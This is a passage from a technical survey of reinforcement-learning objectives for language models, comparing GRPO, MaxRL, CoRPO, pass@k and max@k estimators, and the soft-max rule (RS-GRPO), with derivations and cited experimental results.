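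Dividing by the group's standard deviation can even reverse which way of answering is encouraged. Suppose the policy nearly always answers with Careful, and a group contains seven Careful responses and one Direct. The Direct response is always the only one with a different reward. Its advantage is +2.65 when it works, which is 90% of the time, and −2.65 when it destroys data, for an average of +2.12. This average is the same whether a disaster earns −4 or −4,000. With disasters at −10, subtracting the group mean without dividing would give Direct an average advantage of −0.44, so it would discourage Direct where GRPO encourages it.

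This doesn't contradict the large-group result, which assumes that every group has the same standard deviation. Larger groups restore the preference the mean produces only when they regularly contain disasters. A natural response is to penalise disasters more heavily, and an experiment discussed below, alongside the soft-min rule, tested this.

### Pass-or-fail rewards turn a rule into a prompt weight

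With pass-or-fail rewards, each rule becomes a function $g(p)$ whose derivative is the prompt weight. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular training algorithms, including GRPO, also raise an increasing function of $p$.

Their proof requires that a response's advantage depend only on whether it passes and on how many of the other responses pass. Suppose $s$ of the other $G-1$ responses pass, and call the advantage $b_s$ if this response passes and $a_s$ if it fails. Adding the same constant to both changes nothing on average, for the same reason that a fixed baseline changes nothing. Only the gap $b_s-a_s$ counts, and the expected gradient is $(b_s-a_s)\nabla_\theta p$. Averaging over $s$ gives the prompt weight:

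$$w(p)=g'(p)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,b_s-a_s\,]$$

The prompt weight is therefore the average gap between the advantage of a pass and the advantage of a fail. Under the mean, a pass gets $1-p$ and a fail gets $-p$, so the gap is always 1. GRPO with large groups divides both advantages by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the gap is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, the quantity GRPO increases.

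Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, reach the same objective and give a general method for converting between advantages and objectives. In their derivation for pass@k, the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ is $k$ times the chance that the other $k-1$ samples all fail, because a success raises pass@k only when no other sample succeeds.

| What training raises | $g(p)$ | $w(p)$ | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.95$ |
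|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.59 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | no simple form | no simple form | 2.47 | 1.86 | 2.47 |
| Pass@4 | $1-(1-p)^4$ | $4(1-p)^3$ | 3.43 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Log-probability of success | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 20.00 | 2.00 | 1.05 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since changing the learning rate multiplies the whole row. GRPO gives extra weight to hard prompts, as pass@4 and $\log p$ do, but it gives just as much to prompts that the policy already passes 95% of the time. Raising the pass rate from 98% to 99% adds as much to GRPO's objective as raising it from 1% to 2%, and about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

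A high weight can still produce a small update, because $p$ is hard to move when it is near 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for the update from a group with $k$ passes. It is the average log-probability gradient of the passes minus that of the fails, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Without GRPO's division, the multiplier is the square of this. One pass in eight gives a multiplier of 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it, while an even split gives 0.50 and 0.25. Evenly split groups have the largest multiplier either way, but the ratio of their multiplier to that of other groups is smaller with the division.

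Small groups weaken GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts, because many groups sampled from those prompts contain no passes. At a pass rate of $p=0.05$, Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight delivers 54% of the gradient that the large-group formula predicts. Reaching 95% takes a group of 69, compared with 11 for a prompt at $p=0.5$. They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. About 44% of groups of eight would be all passes or all fails. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise the share of the objective's gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

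Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which also changes the objective. Davis and Recht show that the larger this constant is, the closer GRPO comes to raising the plain mean.

### Is there a reason to prefer one weight?

Davis and Recht find no reason to prefer any other function to $p$ itself, since they all have the same optimum when the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

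The case for the arcsine is mostly statistical. A sample's pass rate is noisier for prompts near $p=0.5$ than for very easy or very hard ones, but the arcsine of its square root has nearly the same noise at every difficulty. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out this connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable.

The weight can still matter over a limited number of steps. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts. The extra weight on hard prompts helped GRPO raise the success probability of the hardest ones, while the version without division stalled.

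The extra weight on easy prompts is harder to defend, and some developers remove it. One way is to multiply each advantage by the group's failure rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the weight then becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 4.36 at $p=0.05$ and 0.23 at $p=0.95$. They find that this is effectively equivalent to sampling difficult prompts more often, as was done for the Kimi 1.5 model.

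The argument that all these functions share an optimum also assumes that a response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that break this assumption, such as a bonus for giving a different answer from the rest of the group. With one such bonus and groups of four, training should settle at a probability of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695. In this setting, the division affects where training settles as well as how fast.

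### Averaging over successes only

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check should maximise $\log p$, just as ordinary supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the correct answer. It also argues that the mean is only a first approximation to this goal.

The method, MaxRL, needs one small change to the basic policy gradient. Instead of adding up the log-probability gradients of the successful responses and dividing by the group size, it divides by the number of successes. The gradient of $\log p$ is exactly the average log-probability gradient among successful responses. A group with at least one success therefore gives the gradient of $\log p$ on average, and a group with none gives nothing. Multiplying the weight for $\log p$ by the chance of at least one success gives

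$$w(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}$$

This is the weight of a harmonic mixture of pass@k objectives, which adds pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on up to pass@G. At $p=0.05$ the weight is 6.7 for groups of eight and 11.2 for groups of 16, and it approaches 20 as groups grow. Extra samples here move the objective closer to $\log p$ as well as reducing noise, which is usually their only effect.

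In code, MaxRL subtracts the group mean and divides by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. Because groups with no successes are skipped, this version's weight is the one for $G-1$ in the formula. When one of eight responses passes, it gets an advantage of 7 and each fail gets −1, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. When seven of eight pass, each pass gets 0.14 and the fail gets −1, compared with 0.38 and −2.65. MaxRL gives a rare success more weight than GRPO does, and a rare failure less.

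The experiments favour MaxRL in several quite different settings:

- **Image classification.** Here the researchers could train on $\log p$ exactly and use the result as a yardstick. Given enough samples, MaxRL closely matched it, while training on the mean made almost no progress from a low initial success rate.
- **Mazes.** They trained a model of about 3 million parameters for 9,000 steps, drawing on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 16 samples per maze did better than GRPO with 128. With only 4 samples, it did better than training on the mean with 128.
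- **School word problems.** A 360-million-parameter model went through the GSM8K training set up to 50 times. GRPO and the mean reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook them at about 30 and finished higher.
- **Harder mathematics.** They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 problems, with 16 samples per problem and 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same coverage.

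These results are good evidence that GRPO's weights are not the best available for such tasks. MaxRL gives more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones, and the results don't show which of these differences matters. The paper suggests that GRPO's weight on easy prompts may contribute to its loss of pass@k, but leaves this for future work. MaxRL also applies only to pass-or-fail rewards, so it doesn't directly address the difference between a −4 and a −4,000.

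In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) questions whether $\log p$ is the right objective. Zheng uses the weight $p^{-\gamma}$, which gives the mean at $\gamma=0$, $\log p$ at $\gamma=1$, and even more emphasis on hard prompts when $\gamma>1$. For each value of $\gamma$ and each group size, Zheng derives advantages whose expected update exactly matches a finite-sample version of the objective.

The derivation shows why values of $\gamma$ above 1 are risky. At $\gamma=1$, every group with a success gets the same multiplier on the average gradient of its successful responses. At $\gamma=2$, a group of eight responses with one success gets 4.5 times the multiplier of a group with eight successes. The largest steps then rely on the fewest successes, so they are noisy. Zheng concludes that the best $\gamma$ depends on the metric developers care about, how easily training can improve each prompt, and the noise.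 This analysis is theoretical and gives a procedure for choosing $\gamma$ during training rather than a recommended value.

### Overconfidence when outcomes are random

So far, a pass has meant the response was right. In some tasks, though, the model must predict an event that is partly random, and GRPO's division does serious damage. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest for a model that states the true probability.

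The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability. The model was a simple table that chose a prediction between 1% and 99% for each category. With GRPO, it learned to predict 1% whenever the true probability was below one half and 99% whenever it was above. The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and data from real laboratory work with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The model had to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes.

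The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. Accuracy hardly differed between the methods, because predicting 99% instead of 70% doesn't change which outcome the model assigns the higher probability.

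A small example shows how the division causes it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a group predicts 70% while the other half predicts 90%. If the event happens, the 90% predictions get 0.25 more reward than the 70% predictions. If it doesn't, they get 1.10 less. On average they get 0.15 less, so the mean favours the honest prediction of 70%. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so the better-scoring predictions get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, however large the gap was. The 90% predictions score better 70% of the time, so their average advantage is +0.4. A prediction of 99% would have the same advantage over 90%, so training keeps pushing predictions towards 100%.

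Larger groups do not solve this, because all the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome. Bereket and Leskovec estimated average advantages with groups of 1,000 and still found a bias towards overconfident predictions. They found a similar bias with a different scoring formula, the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the prediction. Removing the division brought calibration to about the level of PPO in both experiments.

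### Wrong responses that beat a poor group

Subtracting the group mean also has a disputed side effect. When rewards have several levels, a wrong response can get a positive advantage because the rest of the group did even worse. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in a model trained to judge pairs of solutions to coding or mathematics problems. The model rated both solutions and received a reward of 1 or 0.5 for preferring the correct one and −1 or −2 otherwise.

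In one example, the model preferred the wrong solution and received a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so the response had an advantage of +0.125 and training made it more likely. In one early training batch, 18% of responses were both wrong and above their group's mean.

CoRPO replaces the group mean with a fixed threshold, here 0, whenever the mean falls below it, so no wrong response can then have a positive advantage. Once the mean rises above the threshold, CoRPO subtracts the mean as usual, which compares correct responses with each other.

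However, the sign of a single advantage matters less than it seems to. With a baseline of 0, training pushes down responses that earn −1 and −2, but it pushes the −2 response twice as hard. Averaged over many samples, a fixed baseline gives the same update direction as the mean. By the earlier formula for baselines computed from the whole group, CoRPO without the division optimises the mean reward minus a small correction, which is at most one eighth of a point for groups of eight with these rewards. Any large benefit would therefore have to come from the individual steps, such as how far each one shifts the model towards the few responses sampled.

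The measured effects are modest. Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on coding and on mathematics, and tested each version on both. The table gives average accuracy over 16 samples.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

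GRPO did better on the subject it was trained on. CoRPO transferred better from coding to mathematics, but the difference from mathematics to coding was negligible. Garg and colleagues attribute the better transfer to more cautious updates early in training, when CoRPO learns mainly by making wrong responses less likely.

Whether developers should want this repair depends on whether differences between low rewards reflect real differences in quality. Shifting probability from a response scored −2 to one scored −1 is useful progress on a hard prompt if the second response is really better, but it reinforces noise if the gap is an accident of the scoring scheme. The threshold also requires a clear line between right and wrong, which exists for mathematical solutions but often not for everyday advice.

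## Rules that favour the best responses: max@k and the soft-max

A programmer can ask a model for ten versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. The failed versions use only a little computing time. Similarly, max@k scores a policy by the best of its $k$ attempts, and is called pass@k when rewards are pass-or-fail. The soft-max rule also favours the best attempt but gives the others some credit.

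### Estimating the best of k from a larger group

A group with more than $k$ responses contains many subsets of size $k$, and the best reward in each subset is an estimate of max@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, average over all the subsets without having to list them. Sort the rewards from the lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to the highest, $r_{(G)}$. The $i$-th reward is the best in a subset if the other $k-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it, which can happen in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ ways. The estimate is therefore

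$$\widehat{\text{max@}k}=\frac{1}{\binom{G}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{G}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,r_{(i)}$$

With groups of eight and $k=4$, the highest reward gets half the weight, the second highest gets 29%, and the lowest three get none.

Each response also needs an advantage. The policy gradient for one subset multiplies its best reward by the log-probability gradients of all $k$ members, so the worst member gets the same push as the best. *RSPO* (2025) describes this as "hitchhiking". The luck evens out over many groups, but the updates are noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline. We can describe the main ones with three averages:

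- $u_i$ is the average best reward over subsets of size $k$ that contain response $i$.
- $v_i$ is the average best reward over subsets of size $k$ that leave it out.
- $w_i$ is the average best reward over subsets of size $k-1$ that leave it out.

Neither $v_i$ nor $w_i$ depends on response $i$, so subtracting either one leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, derive $u_i$ itself as a transformed reward. Walder and Karkhanis use $u_i-w_i$ in the experiments with their method, PKPO. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, use $u_i-v_i$ in theirs, MaxPO, as Parmas and colleagues do. For the earlier group with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 3 and $k=2$, the methods give these advantages, leaving out a factor of $k/G$ that they all share:

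| Method | Advantage | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagirov and colleagues | $u_i$ | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| The same, minus the group mean | $u_i-\bar u$ | −0.50 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| PKPO | $u_i-w_i$ | 0 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| MaxPO | $u_i-v_i$ | −1.00 | −0.33 | 2.33 |

Under MaxPO, the second-best response of the four has a slightly negative advantage because pairs that contain it have an average best reward of 1.67, while pairs without it average 2.

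Takashiro and colleagues prove that MaxPO's advantages sum to zero in every group. The second row of the table is exactly half of the last row, and in general the ratio is $1-k/G$. A constant like this only changes the step size, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes it. So several methods that seem different make essentially the same update. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another of these methods and reports that its learning signal peaks on harder problems than in ordinary training.

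When $k$ equals the group size, $u_i-w_i$ becomes the leave-one-out advantage of Tang and colleagues. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, such a group produces an update only if exactly one response passes. This happens with probability $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the probability that a response passes. For $k=4$, this is 25% at $p=0.5$ and 0.4% at $p=0.9$.

In a toy problem from Walder and Karkhanis, the policy draws a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training can move only the mean. The reward is the square of the number if it is between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. As $k$ grows, the best mean moves closer to 1. More draws then exceed 1 and get no reward, but the best of $k$ draws lands closer to 1.

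Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with $k$ set to 1, 2, 4 or 8, then tested them on MATH. For each of these values, the version trained with that $k$ had the highest pass@k. For Gemma, training with $k=8$ instead of $k=1$ raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. They also report that lowering $k$ during training (annealing) can improve both pass@1 and pass@16. Tang and colleagues saw only a slight advantage on MATH with an 8-billion-parameter model and $k=4$, but larger gains on programming problems.

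The choice of reward can matter more than any of this. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with ordinary GRPO on programming contest problems. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7% and pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. When only solutions that passed every test earned a reward, pass@1 fell to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%. They therefore applied max@k to the fraction of tests passed. They also extended the estimator to training that reuses each batch for several updates, and reported gains of up to 3.7 percentage points in max@k over other methods.

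### Advantages that are never negative

Jiang and colleagues got much worse results with PKPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PKPO averaged a pass@1 of 16.7% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.4% for GRPO. Even its pass@32 was slightly lower, at 36.6% compared with 37.5%. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed early in training.

They attribute the collapse to the lack of negative advantages. Adding a response to a subset can't lower the subset's best reward, so $u_i-w_i$ is never below zero. The effect is easiest to see with pass-or-fail rewards. For groups of four and $k=2$, the advantages of a pass and a fail are:

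| Passes in the group | PKPO: pass, fail | MaxPO: pass, fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0 | 0.33, −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0 | 0, 0 |

The two methods have the same expected gradient, so the damage must come from individual steps. With three passes in the group, MaxPO does nothing, while PKPO makes those three responses more likely. Their extra probability comes from all other possible responses, including correct ones that were not sampled. The next group is then more likely to contain the same three responses, and training raises their probability again. A negative advantage instead moves probability from a failed response to all the alternatives.

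Jiang and colleagues compared whole methods, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the advantages' sign. Takashiro and colleagues come closer to isolating it, because MaxPO differs from PKPO only in its baseline. They trained two models with $k=2$ and evaluated them with 1,024 samples per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. MaxPO's average pass@256 was 5.2% higher than PKPO's on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the Llama model, an estimate of gradient noise was 77.4% lower by the end of training. The baseline therefore matters, but these gaps are far smaller than a collapse.

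### Majority voting rewards the most common answer

Tang and colleagues also train on a rule that rewards agreement. The policy answers a question $k$ times, and only the most common final answer earns a reward. A response's advantage is again the group's score minus the group's score without that response.

Suppose three of five responses to a mathematics question say 12 and two say 7, and that a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. If 12 is right, removing one of the 12s leaves a tie, worth 0 on average, so each 12 gets an advantage of 1. If 7 is right, each 12 gets −1, but the two correct responses get 0. If four responses say 12 and one says 7, removing any one response leaves the result unchanged, so every advantage is 0 whichever answer is right. Ties aside, the policy learns from a group only when the leading answer is ahead by one vote.

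Majority voting gives a very different prompt weight from pass@k. If a question has only two possible answers and $k=3$, the chance that the vote is right is $3p^2-2p^3$, so the weight is $6p(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ the weight is 1.5, compared with 0.75 for pass@3. At $p=0.05$ it is 0.29, compared with 2.71. Majority voting therefore concentrates training on questions where the right answer is close to winning, and does little for a right answer that the policy rarely gives. It suits tasks with short answers and no checker at deployment, where a rare correct answer is no use because nobody could pick it out.

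### RS-GRPO: the soft-max rule on five models

Jiang and colleagues propose RS-GRPO (risk-sensitive GRPO), which replaces GRPO's advantage with the soft-max advantage. In their test with 100 options, described earlier, a large $\beta$ let the policy escape a peak that trapped it when it was trained on the mean. They also prove that, from any starting policy, one exact update with any sufficiently large $\beta$ makes the best option more likely. But beyond some threshold, a larger $\beta$ gives a smaller improvement.

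This limit follows from the shape of the advantage. Let $\pi^*$ be the probability of the best option. When $\beta$ is large, that option dominates the average of $e^{\beta r}$, and its advantage approaches

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{1}{\pi^*}-1\right)$$

which shrinks as $\beta$ grows. In the earlier example with options worth 1, 0.6 and 0, one update with $\beta=8$ raised the best option from 1% to 1.04%. With $\beta=100$, it reaches only 1.02%. A higher learning rate could make up for this, but with real samples the update would then depend heavily on a few top responses.

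They trained five language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for three of them.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@1 | 6.7% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| | pass@32 | 30.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 4.9% | 26.6% | 28.6% |
| | pass@32 | 28.7% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
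| Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@1 | 14.8% | 27.7% | 30.3% |
| | pass@32 | 38.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

Across the experiments, RS-GRPO's pass@32 averaged about 4 points higher than GRPO's. Its pass@1 was about the same or higher, with gains of around 2 points on three of the models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the training data used in the table, two rival pass@k methods reached a pass@32 of 49.8% and 51.0%, higher than RS-GRPO's, but their pass@1 was lower. The soft-max rule's main advantage here is that it sacrifices little single-attempt accuracy. Jiang and colleagues recommend $\beta=2$ as a compromise.

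For several models, GRPO did worse than the untrained model at more than 256 attempts per problem. RS-GRPO still did better than the untrained model in some of these cases, but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RS-GRPO also produced more distinct final answers than GRPO in 1,024 attempts per problem. Competition problems like these have one correct answer, so nearly all of the extra answers must be wrong, and the variety is useful only if the right answer also turns up more often. RS-GRPO did solve more problems overall, with 8% going from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under RS-GRPO and 3% going the other way. But it was a little less reliable on some easy problems, as 3% went from always solved to usually solved and only 1% went the other way.

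### SoftmaxGRPO and small groups

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, arrive at nearly the same update. They give each response a weight proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, scale the weights to average 1 over the group, and subtract 1. With $\beta = 1/\tau$, this is RS-GRPO's advantage multiplied by $\beta$. Their main addition is to explain what quantity the update increases when groups are of realistic size.

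With pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, the prompt weight is

$$w(p)=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{1-p+p\,e^{\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, the weight is nearly the same for every prompt, as under the mean. As $\beta$ grows, the weight approaches $1/p$, the weight for the log-probability of success. In a finite group, the large-$\beta$ limit is exactly the weight used in the usual implementation of MaxRL, which averages over successes only. Hernandez and colleagues used $\beta=10$ for school word problems. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, their update was almost identical to MaxRL's.

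With three or more reward levels, the update from a small group is generally not the gradient of any objective. Each response's weight depends on the other responses in the group, and Hernandez and colleagues show with groups of two that updates weighted this way need not correspond to a single objective. In the limit of large groups, the update raises the soft-max objective.

The measured gain over GRPO on the GSM8K word problems was larger with a weak reward than with an exact checker. With an exact checker and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GSM8K accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for GRPO, and the differences on two other tasks were under 1 point. With a weak reward based on textual similarity to a reference answer, GSM8K accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO. GSM8K prompts that the model already passed at least 90% of the time contributed 10% of the gradient, compared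 with 36% under GRPO.

### Image generators that lose their best images

Rules that favour the best responses are also useful outside language. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, studied image generators whose users can request several images and keep the best. They asked whether an improvement in the average image survives this selection. Let $\Delta Q(u)$ be the change that training makes to the reward at rank $u$. The improvement in the best of $N$ images is then

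$$\int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

which uses the same rank weight as max@k. Training can therefore raise the average reward and still make the best of many images worse, if the top ranks get worse.

This happened with images that had to combine specified objects and attributes. The table gives Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average best scores on GenEval2, a harder benchmark than the one used in training. FlowGRPO is a version of GRPO for image generators.

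| Images per prompt | Before training | FlowGRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.219 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.414 | 0.462 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.647 | 0.700 |

Wang and Ying's alternative, QUPO, maximises a weighted sum of max@1, max@2 and so on up to a chosen limit, using the same kind of advantage as MaxPO for each term. It still outscored the untrained generator at 128 images, but by a much smaller margin than at one image. On a second benchmark, ConceptMix, QUPO and the untrained generator scored almost the same at 128 images.

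The reversal also depended on the task. When the images had to contain legible text, ordinary training stayed ahead, but its lead shrank as the number of images grew. On prompts scored for human preference, its lead stayed about the same. Developers can check for a reversal before changing the training rule by measuring the best of many samples as well as the average.

### Searching for one record-breaking solution

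The strongest case for ignoring average performance comes from scientific search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single open problem and keep only the best solution it finds. The model can perform poorly on average because nobody will use it again.

The mean suits this task badly. Suppose the fastest known version of a program takes 2,000 microseconds, and the reward is the inverse of the running time. A version that takes 1,900 microseconds might require a breakthrough, but its reward is only about 5% higher. Training on the mean could also lead the model to produce safe solutions instead of risky ones that might set a record.

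TTT-Discover uses the soft-max rule. No fixed $\beta$ worked well across tasks. A large value made training unstable early on, and a small one gave almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore chooses $\beta$ separately for each group. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes the procedure, which adjusts $\beta$ until the KL divergence between the soft-max weights and equal weights is $\ln 2$. The weights are then as concentrated, by this measure, as if half of the group shared all the weight equally. If every reward doubles, $\beta$ halves, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the weights.

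Each run used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and generated 512 solutions in each of 50 steps, at a cost of about $500. The results included:

- a program for A100 graphics chips that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry
- a bound of 0.380876 on a problem of Erdős about overlapping sets, where lower is better and the previous best was 0.380924
- a score of 567,062 in a past programming contest, compared with 566,997 for the best human entry.

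These records don't isolate the effect of the soft-max rule, because TTT-Discover also restarts from promising earlier solutions, which it ranks partly by the best result each has led to. *CURIO* (2026) points out that a larger $\beta$ in this rule may reduce exploration of promising directions that still earn low rewards, and adds a bonus for outcomes that are hard to predict.

### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

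For a single prompt, pass@k and pass@1 never conflict, because the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by the prompt weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is never negative. Yet Walder and Karkhanis found that training for a higher $k$ lowered pass@1.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict to the parameters that prompts share. Suppose one parameter affects four prompts. The policy passes three of them 90% of the time and the fourth 5% of the time. Increasing the parameter raises the success probability on each of the first three and lowers it by the same amount on the fourth. Training on the mean increases the parameter, because three prompts gain and one loses. Under pass@4, each easy prompt has a weight of 0.004 and the hard one has a weight of 3.43, so training decreases the parameter, which raises pass@4 and lowers pass@1.

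For the general condition, let $J_1$ and $J_k$ be pass@1 and pass@k averaged over prompts. Let $a(x)$ be the inner product between prompt $x$'s gradient of $p$ and the average gradient $\nabla J_1$. It is positive if improving the prompt also tends to improve the average. Then, with $w$ for the prompt weight,

$$\langle\nabla J_k,\nabla J_1\rangle=\mathbb{E}[w]\,\lVert\nabla J_1\rVert^2+\mathrm{cov}(w,a)$$

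The first term is never negative. The two gradients conflict when the covariance is below $-\mathbb{E}[w]\,\lVert\nabla J_1\rVert^2$, which happens when the gradients of prompts with large weights oppose the average gradient strongly enough. Hard prompts whose gradients point in the same direction as the others cause no conflict. If the interfering prompts are all harder than the rest, a large enough $k$ guarantees a conflict, and $k=2$ is enough in the example with four prompts.

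Barakat and colleagues looked for this pattern in two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the larger one on 464 MATH problems that it usually solved and 86 that it rarely solved. The average of $a(x)$ was positive with equal weights and negative with pass@k weights, and the hard problems tended to pull against the average. However, the test left out problems of medium difficulty, which makes a conflict easier to find, and it used gradients from only the final hidden layer.

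Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs and tested it on 500 held-out problems. Training raised pass@8 from 83.8% to 85.5% but lowered pass@1 from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients fell from 0.03 at the start of training to −0.25 at the end.

A KL penalty can produce a milder version of this trade-off without any interference. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the best policy for pass@k with a penalty. It is the same policy that ordinary training would produce if each prompt had its own penalty coefficient,

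$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\lambda}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

where $p^*$ is the success probability after training. Easy prompts get a stronger penalty and hard prompts a weaker one. With $\lambda=0.5$, ordinary training raises a success probability of 50% to 88%, and one of 5% to 28%. Training for pass@4 raises them to 61% and 34%. The hard prompt gains 6 points relative to ordinary training, and the easy one gives up 27.

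This result also reduces the compute needed to train for pass@k. Matrenok and colleagues estimate the success probabilities once, from the reference model, and then adjust the penalty or the reward for each prompt. Their method needs only one response per prompt during training and performed as well as one that samples many responses.

The soft-max rule shifts weight toward hard prompts less drastically than pass@4 does. At $\beta=2$, a prompt with $p=0.1$ gets about four times the weight of one with $p=0.9$, compared with 729 times under pass@4. This smaller shift may be why RS-GRPO largely kept its pass@1.

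### Is pass@k a good training target?

Under the mean, raising a success probability from 0.9 to 1 is worth as much as raising one from 0 to 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues argue that the first is often much easier, because the model only has to concentrate on solutions it already knows, which they call *sharpening*. The argument for pass@k is that sharpening brings almost no benefit if a user will make ten attempts. As *RSPO* points out, a policy with $p=0.5$ fails ten times in a row less than once in a thousand tries, so training might as well move on to other prompts.

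Training on the mean reward does not always reduce breadth, though. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after training with GRPO. Pass@1 rose from 19.2% to 42.6%, and pass@32 rose from 62.7% to 69.4%. For some models, the losses that Jiang and colleagues report appear only at much larger numbers of attempts, so the case for pass@k depends on how many attempts people will make.

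Training for pass@k also does little for problems that the model almost never solves, because a group with no successes gives no signal, however much weight the rule would give a success. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on such problems. Training for pass@k did not increase the share that the model could solve, and larger values of $k$ did worse than ordinary training. Showing the model the first part of a human-written solution during training did help, because the model could then reach some correct answers. Part of the improvement carried over to the same problems without the hint.

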